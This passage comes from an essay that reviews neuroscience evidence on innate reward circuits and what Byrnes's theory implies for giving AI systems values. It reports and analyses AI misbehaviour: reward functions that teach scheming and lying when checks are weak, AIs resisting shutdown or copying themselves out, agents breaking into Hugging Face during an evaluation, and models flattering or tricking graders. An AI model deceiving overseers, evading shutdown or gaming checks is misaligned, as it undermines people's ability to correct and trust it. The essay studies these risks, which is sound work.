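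The groups overlap slightly, so their counts add up to more than 5,205. The three groups centered on the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 3,875 clusters, about three-quarters of the neuronal total, although some of these clusters belong to the amygdala and cerebellum, which Byrnes counts as learning regions. The cortex and related structures have far fewer clusters, despite being 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures. The real gap may be larger, because big midbrain and hindbrain neurons often die when researchers separate the cells.

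The count of types matches Marblestone's prediction, but some other measures are less favorable. The many types in the hypothalamus and brainstem differ only slightly from one another, whereas the fewer types in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum are very distinct. Yao and colleagues also found more types in a single cortical area than in many of the small nuclei of the hypothalamus and brainstem. But Langlieb and colleagues counted the types needed to cover 95% of the mapped cells in each small structure, and ranked the midbrain first, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla. Neither team can be sure that every cluster is a real cell type.

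A more basic problem is that innate wiring serves many purposes besides reward. The circuits that control breathing, body temperature and hormone release also need specific connections between neurons, but they don't have to send teaching signals to the cortex. Yao and colleagues suggest that these regions have so many dedicated cell types because they handle survival functions such as feeding, reproduction and keeping the body's chemistry stable. The atlases are good evidence that innate circuitry is concentrated where Byrnes says it is, but they can't show how much of it produces teaching signals.

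Yao and colleagues' explanation also challenges claim (b). They suggest that these survival circuits are ancient and have changed little, while the cortex and other upper regions have diversified faster. If squirrels and beavers learn different things because their innate signals differ, the hypothalamus and brainstem should have changed a good deal recently. The atlases cover only one species, so they can't settle the matter. A small number of altered cells might also be enough to make acorns or sticks rewarding.

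The atlases fit Marblestone's recent view of the cortex better than his original one. If each patch of cortex had its own built-in cost function, we might expect neighboring patches to contain different cells, but they often share cell types. However, gene activity reveals little about how cells connect, so both teams could have missed differences in wiring.

### Teaching signals in flies, birds and mice

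Better evidence comes from neurons that researchers have observed sending teaching signals. The classic example is the dopamine signal in mammals, which encodes how much better or worse a reward was than the animal expected. This strongly supports the idea that brains learn from reward, but a simple machine learning algorithm would also use a single signal of this kind, and the thesis requires many different signals.

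According to the Asterisk essay, the fruit fly's brain contains about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which respond to various combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues. Each kind sends its signal to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning associations. One compartment might learn which smells predict food while another learns which predict injury. Marblestone thinks these compartments look somewhat like Thought Assessors. They show that even a tiny brain can train different circuits with different innate signals. But a smell is a very simple input, so it remains unclear whether the same arrangement would work for something as abstract as status.

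A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices its own version thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the learned song without adjusting it further.

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes uses the songbird to explain why a brain might need several rewards for one skill. If a single signal rewarded better singing, a bad singer, which most needs to practice, would find practice least rewarding. If the signal rewarded improvement instead, a bird that improved slowly would lose interest. The solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more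 reward for practicing when the song sounds worse. Byrnes says birds evolved this solution, citing work by the neuroscientists Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg.

Song learning in birds is probably the best biological example of a bootstrap cost function. The bird is born with a tendency to copy, experience supplies the song to copy, and the error signal depends on both. This example supports claim (b) well, because the error signal determines what the bird becomes good at. It gives little support to claim (a), because the bird needs thousands of attempts even with a dedicated teaching signal.

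For social needs in mammals, the Asterisk essay points to the hypothalamus. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant, push the mouse to seek company, and increase its social contact when it rejoins other mice. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that combine an animal's drive state with social contact to control mating. These circuits do much more than keep the body running, and an unpleasant state that an animal works to escape is at least close to a negative reward. But both findings concern immediate behavior. To show that the loneliness circuit also drives learning, researchers could silence it in young mice, turn it back on in adulthood, and test whether the mice lacked social skills that other mice learn.

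### Innate skills, prepared brains and bigger brains

Zador's case for innate behavior starts with animals that have had little time to learn. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig their own species' kind. Zador also argues that, other things being equal, a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up, because more of the first species' young survive and they breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, as when an animal has to find out where the local fruit trees are.

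The spider has had no time to learn, so its behavior must come from its innate wiring. Byrnes can accept this, since he attributes such behavior to the Steering Subsystem. The deer mice are harder to interpret. Byrnes points out that a bird could be born able to recognize a good song but not to sing one. It would then have to learn to sing by trial and error, yet everyone would call the skill innate. A mouse might likewise be born finding certain tunnels satisfying and learn to dig them. The fostering experiment shows that pups don't copy the burrow from their mothers, but it doesn't show whether they inherit the digging routine or a preference for the finished burrow.

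A stronger rival view holds that the cortex itself has innate skills. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the idea of a general learner with the "evolved modularity" hypothesis, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind consists largely of systems evolved to solve particular problems. Face recognition is a good candidate for such a system. People who lose a small region of cortex called the fusiform face area have permanent trouble with faces, but this shows only that the adult region is specialized, which could be the result of learning. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them the first time they see them. That preference could come from the superior colliculus, whose innate face detector would then direct the animal's attention to the faces from which its cortex learns. Zador himself allows for a mixture, in which innate circuitry provides a scaffold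 and experience fills in the particular faces.

Byrnes's main argument against innate cortical skills is that the cortex looks too uniform. Its areas differ in layer thickness, long-range connections and other respects, but he thinks they all run much the same algorithm. Since these areas handle jobs as different as vision and language, he sees no way to explain how their skills came to differ except by learning. The argument depends on the cortex being this uniform, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it is.

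A milder alternative is that evolution partly prepares the cortex before experience begins, much as developers pretrain a model before fine-tuning it. If experimenters keep an animal's eyelids shut so that it never sees, neurons in its visual cortex still respond selectively to lines at particular angles. This selectivity could be innate knowledge, or it could come from waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retinas before the eyes open. Blocking these waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. The cortex may therefore be learning from scratch, but from data that genes have arranged for it. That would be consistent with Byrnes's account of the cortex, but it would also mean that evolution had shaped learning by supplying data, without adding a new loss function.

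Evolution could also simply have built a bigger learner. By Byrnes's figures, the telencephalon makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots and 51% in chickens. Marblestone told Patel that enlarging the cortex probably takes few genetic changes, since it mostly means making more of what a mouse already has. The small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees therefore doesn't favor either a bigger learner or better rewards, because either could take few changes. Patel suggested that the cortex itself had improved, citing the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that neuron numbers scale better with size in primate brains than in rodent brains. Marblestone said this was possible, but leaned toward the view that the ability was largely there already and that social instincts made expanding it advantageous.

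On that view, a larger cortex and better rewards each made the other more useful. A larger cortex is more useful to an animal that wants to watch and listen to its elders, because the animal can learn to make a spear without inventing one. This is plausible, but it makes the word "mainly" in the thesis hard to defend. If each change helped only because the other also happened, there is no clear way to say which contributed more.

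### What simple losses have achieved in machines

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token and then reward it for results, such as solving a math problem or writing code that passes a test. Patel said that when an attempt succeeds, this second stage reinforces every token in it, including those that didn't help. Marblestone called this "a really dumb form of RL" (reinforcement learning) because it uses no value function to evaluate the intermediate steps. He found it "kind of crazy that this is working".

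It has since worked very well. The evaluation organization METR measures how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete about half the time, and has found that this length is growing rapidly. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so expert ability in such work doesn't require a large collection of evolved, specialized losses. Zador's 2019 judgment that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning is also out of date, and the progress since then counts against his expectation that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities.

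None of this refutes claim (a), because the models reached this level with vastly more text than any person reads or hears. They also had help from human drives. People wrote most of the text because they were curious, wanted to teach someone, or hoped to impress their colleagues, and a model that predicts the text benefits from the effort those motives produced. An infant has to find out what is worth attending to without such a collection of text.

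The comparison with humans can also mislead by understating how much data people learn from. Zador mentions a system that trained on more than 10 million labeled question-and-answer pairs about images. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many. This shows that children don't learn mainly from labels, but they also take in an enormous amount of unlabeled sight and sound. That experience is partly why new drivers need so few lessons.

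Other methods may also reduce the data a system needs without changing its loss function. Marblestone mentioned work based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, which builds into a vision system's architecture the assumption that surfaces form the boundaries of objects and can hide one another, so the system may need less training. A proper test of claim (a) would give the same learner the same limited data and change only its teaching signals. Singh and colleagues did roughly this in their corridors, where the right reward made an enormous difference, but their learner had almost no memory. Supporting the thesis would require a similar result from a learner that already learns well.

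## What it implies for giving AI systems values

Claim (c), that innate signals explain what people value, matters most for giving values to a machine. Byrnes approaches it by asking which innate drives an intelligent system could do without.

A curiosity drive seems hard to leave out, at least early on. A system that knows nothing has no reason to explore, and programs made little progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very few rewards, until researchers rewarded them for novelty. Byrnes thinks developers could probably switch the drive off later, because a system trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, will by then have learned that surprises are often useful. He suspects that a young learner also needs some pull toward people and language, because curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever.

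He puts social instincts, such as sympathy, guilt and the sense of fairness, among the drives that intelligence doesn't need. His evidence is that people with very different social instincts still have general intelligence. He mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science and carry out elaborate plans. They can also correctly explain what honor or justice requires, but don't care about it.

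These examples show less than they seem to. Byrnes himself says that sociopaths keep some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. All these people also grew up among others with ordinary social instincts, who taught them to speak and wrote the books they learned from. A whole population without such instincts might never have developed science. That hardly matters for AI, because developers can give a machine everything people have already written.

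In his interview with Patel, Marblestone brought up the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Patel pointed out that a machine able to learn physics and build spaceships would need drives that make it learn. Marblestone agreed, but thought the set of drives it needed was "pretty minimal", and perhaps smaller for a system that starts out as a language model. He concluded that a very powerful system without most human drives is probably possible, and that its goal might be to make paperclips. He therefore sees the Steering Subsystem as more useful for understanding human ethics than for making AI more capable.

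### Why the right reward is hard to write

Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has. The obvious way to get an AI to make money is to reward it whenever a bank balance goes up. Byrnes expects this to work until the AI can borrow the money or hack into the bank. The programmer could then penalize dishonest methods, but Byrnes sees a central difficulty with doing that.

A negative reward for lying can only follow a detected lie, so in practice it is a negative reward for getting caught. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that any such function will eventually produce an AI that acts cooperative while looking for chances to escape control.

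An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose an honest answer earns 0, a successful lie earns 1, and a lie that inspectors catch earns –10. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the average reward for lying is:

(1 – *p*) × 1 – *p* × 10 = 1 – 11*p*

Lying therefore earns a positive reward on average when *p*, the chance of being caught, is below about 9%. If inspectors catch 20% of all lies, the average reward for lying is –1.2, and a learner that treats all lies alike will become honest. Now suppose half the lies are easy to check, and inspectors catch 38% of those but only 2% of the rest. The average reward is then –3.18 for the easy cases and +0.78 for the hard ones, so a learner that can tell them apart will learn to lie when checking is hard. Raising the penalty to 50 would just about stop this, until the learner found lies that were even harder to catch.

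Byrnes expects a capable learner to distinguish lies that people can check from those they can't. A program can already learn that the ghosts in *Pac-Man* are dangerous except when they turn blue, so "lying is bad except when nobody can check" shouldn't be too complicated to learn. He also doubts that honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, would remove the desire to break rules. Even after guards have caught and punished a prisoner several times, he will still leave if a riot opens the gates.

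The comparison with a prisoner assumes that the AI already has settled desires when it is punished. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, but an AI in training may not have settled desires yet, and punishment could affect which ones it forms. Byrnes answers that inspectors never catch everything, so the AI will also have learned from experience that some rule-breaking benefits it. How much this matters depends on how often inspectors miss something and how well the AI can predict when they will.

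Even a perfect reward function wouldn't determine what an AI wants. An agent judges a plan it has never tried using its value function, a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the actual reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but many people never try it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an opioid addiction change their own reward function by taking naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects.

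Most people would call this sensible, but a programmer whose AI did the same would find that it had rejected the reward function and perhaps edited it. Training can correct the value function after a bad plan, but that is too late if the plan was for the AI to copy itself out of the lab.

### Evolution's mixed record

A programmer is in roughly the position evolution was in. Natural selection favored rewards that led to more surviving offspring, yet hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. For example, people enjoy sex but use contraception. An AI that departed from its programmer's intentions in the same way might behave as intended for years, then stop when a new technology gave it other options.

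Byrnes draws a more hopeful lesson in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Human rewards sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms, so reward functions that make an agent care about others must exist. But compassion, like contraception, was not a goal of natural selection. It presumably spread because it helped people who lived in small groups and depended on one another. Its existence shows that rewards can produce compassion, but not that a designer who wants a particular value can reliably get it. Byrnes also points out that some sociopaths grow up in loving families. He takes this as evidence that innate drives matter more than upbringing, though it also means that evolution's method sometimes fails to produce compassion.

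Evolution could continue despite failures because a bad mutation usually harmed only one animal and its offspring. Developers also work by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, and if necessary turn it off, change the reward and try again. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes warns that this will stop working once an AI can foresee that its programmers might turn it off and can plan to prevent it.

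### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes thinks people partly escape the lying problem because their rewards respond to thoughts as well as behavior. He proposes two social rewards. Sympathy Reward makes people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward makes them feel good when they believe that a friend or someone they admire thinks well of them. Both rely on Thought Assessors to carry reactions over from real encounters to mere thoughts.

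Approval Reward doesn't require an audience, because imagining how one would look to a friend brings a faint version of it. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. He thinks pride is this faint reward. Someone who returns a lost wallet in secret can feel proud at once. Pride gives less reason to scheme than wanting to impress a friend tomorrow does, because pride depends on what the person is doing now, while impressing the friend is a future goal that a lie might achieve.

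But pride also depends on whose approval a person wants. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone feels proud of mocking a stranger's skinny jeans because his friends prefer baggy ones. An AI with this drive might adopt the standards of whomever it happened to admire.

To show how these rewards differ from behaviorist ones, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a series of bargains. On the first day, he can protect 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien he will never meet. He accepts. The bargains get worse, until he can get his spouse a small bubble tea by destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, but he refuses because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI with a behaviorist reward would not find that thought unpleasant. If it had been rewarded for accepting each earlier bargain, it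 would have learned to accept the next.

It is less obvious why people don't gradually learn to stop caring about those who are absent. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which responds even to thoughts about them but is updated only when innate circuits sense that someone is present. This explanation is similar to the one for why the word "spider" stays frightening, and is just as speculative.

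The pause in learning is one solution to a wider problem that Byrnes calls "sculpting". Training shapes an agent's desires to fit its reward function. If the desires fit too closely, the agent exploits every mistake in the function, perhaps by kidnapping its human raters' families to get better ratings. If training stops early, the agent's desires depend on what it happened to learn first and on how it extends its concepts to new situations. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution. He thinks turning off all such learning after a fixed time is too crude, and he doesn't know exactly which updates a designer should prevent.

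A reward that responds to what goes on inside an agent doesn't necessarily make the agent kind. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes thinks it makes AI harder to control, since an agent might prefer satisfying its curiosity to doing what people want. Agents might also learn to avoid thoughts that bring a negative reward, as people do when they would rather not know how a slaughterhouse works. A designer would need a thought detector that kept working even as the AI learned ways around it.

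Byrnes wants a research field of reward function design because of these gaps. He says existing work has produced only a few interesting ideas, such as curiosity rewards, extra rewards for intermediate steps, and methods that infer a person's goals from their behavior, and he would like dozens more. In his ranking of research priorities, he gives the program four stars out of five, or five when it focuses on controlling an AI's motivations.

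### The case from language models

Developers may not need to build any of these drives by hand. *Alignment is proven tractable* recalls that in 2014 nobody could write a mathematical objective that captured the ambiguities of language or the complexity of what people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the value-loading problem. Today's language models learn such concepts from human writing. Developers can write a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and have a second model grade the first model's answers against it. The grader can recognize dishonesty without anyone defining it in code. It does part of a Thought Assessor's job by letting the reward depend on learned concepts.

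In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. Byrnes grants in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that Claude's apparent niceness is some reason to feel good about current models, but says the reasons for comfort have been weakening.

He attributes the niceness to imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would write and then writes it, and that it isn't ruthless because most people aren't. He doesn't expect this to last. If models continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and another kind of AI will overtake them. If developers instead train the models to find whatever actions achieve a goal,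 he thinks the models will become ruthless by default.

A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of humans would also imitate how humans invent things. People invented writing in pursuit of their goals without becoming ruthless, so a model might copy their restraint along with their inventiveness. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process of learning it.

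Byrnes sets a high standard for going beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have made the kind of scientific progress humanity has. He thought the models of early 2026 could not do this, and nobody has tried anything on that scale since.

He has also used business as a test, writing in January 2026 that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. Models now often finish software tasks that take a person a day or more, but that is still far short of running a company for years.

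In July 2026 Byrnes restated his position in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He argued that imitation teaches a model something with every token, whereas reinforcement learning needs far more tokens to teach it anything new. Rewards may therefore mainly make a model better at choosing when to use methods it already knows.

Even if that is right, rewards could still determine a model's values. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that imitation gives a model many possible ways to behave, and that later reinforcement learning selects among them. When another model interprets a constitution and turns it into a score, it is acting as a fairly complex reward function. On this view, companies that train language models are already designing reward functions, though with little theory to guide them.

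Byrnes accepts at least that the training signals matter. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), he matches each one to a typical failure:

| Training signal | Typical failure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
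| Automatic checks, such as software tests | Satisfying the check by any means | The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 |
| Approval from another model | Tricking the grader, especially on hard tasks | Models presenting poor work as a success |

He says that a model grader usually isn't as rigidly literal as an automatic check, because it can follow the common-sense meaning of an instruction. That supports the case for constitutions, though a grader that sees only the answer still can't penalize a lie it doesn't detect.

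In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Byrnes treats the break-in as the kind of cheating that automatic checks encourage, and he mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.

These incidents suggest that the values models get from text and grading are not yet dependable. They don't show that human-like social drives would work better, since nobody has built an AI with them. Approval Reward might make some cheating worse, because an agent that wanted its teammates' approval would have another reason to cheat if they accepted cheating.

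### Mapping the steering circuits

The Asterisk essay suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, to learn how evolution produces social values. Marblestone thinks this could also turn a suggestion by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton into a research program. Hinton noted that maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a far more capable adult.

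The comparison would require connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. Marblestone told Patel that researchers still don't know basic facts such as how many kinds of teaching signals a mammal's brain has. Finding out one experiment at a time would take far too long.

The standard method uses electron microscopes to image extremely thin slices of brain. The first complete mouse connectome would cost several billion dollars this way, according to an estimate that Marblestone attributed to the Wellcome Trust. E11 Bio, which Convergent Research helped start, uses light microscopes instead. Light doesn't damage the tissue, so researchers can wash it and image it again to identify the molecules at each synapse. E11 Bio aims to cut the cost of a mouse connectome to the low tens of millions of dollars.

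A human brain is about 1,000 times bigger, so a complete map would still cost tens of billions of dollars at that rate. Marblestone would start with a whole mouse brain, a human Steering Subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts, which he estimates would cost hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars. The maps wouldn't directly measure the strength of each connection or show what a circuit does, so researchers would still need to record brain activity in living animals and run experiments to identify the rewards.

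The Asterisk essay says that if large language models turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory will have little relevance to AI safety. Even a complete understanding of human steering might not carry over to a superintelligence. Researchers may also not have time to finish the work. In December 2025, Marblestone conceded to Patel that it wouldn't be very practical or relevant under "AI 2027", a forecast of extremely fast AI progress. His own guess was that transformative AI was about ten years away, and he thought the brain maps would need "a really big push" to be ready by then. The length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months.
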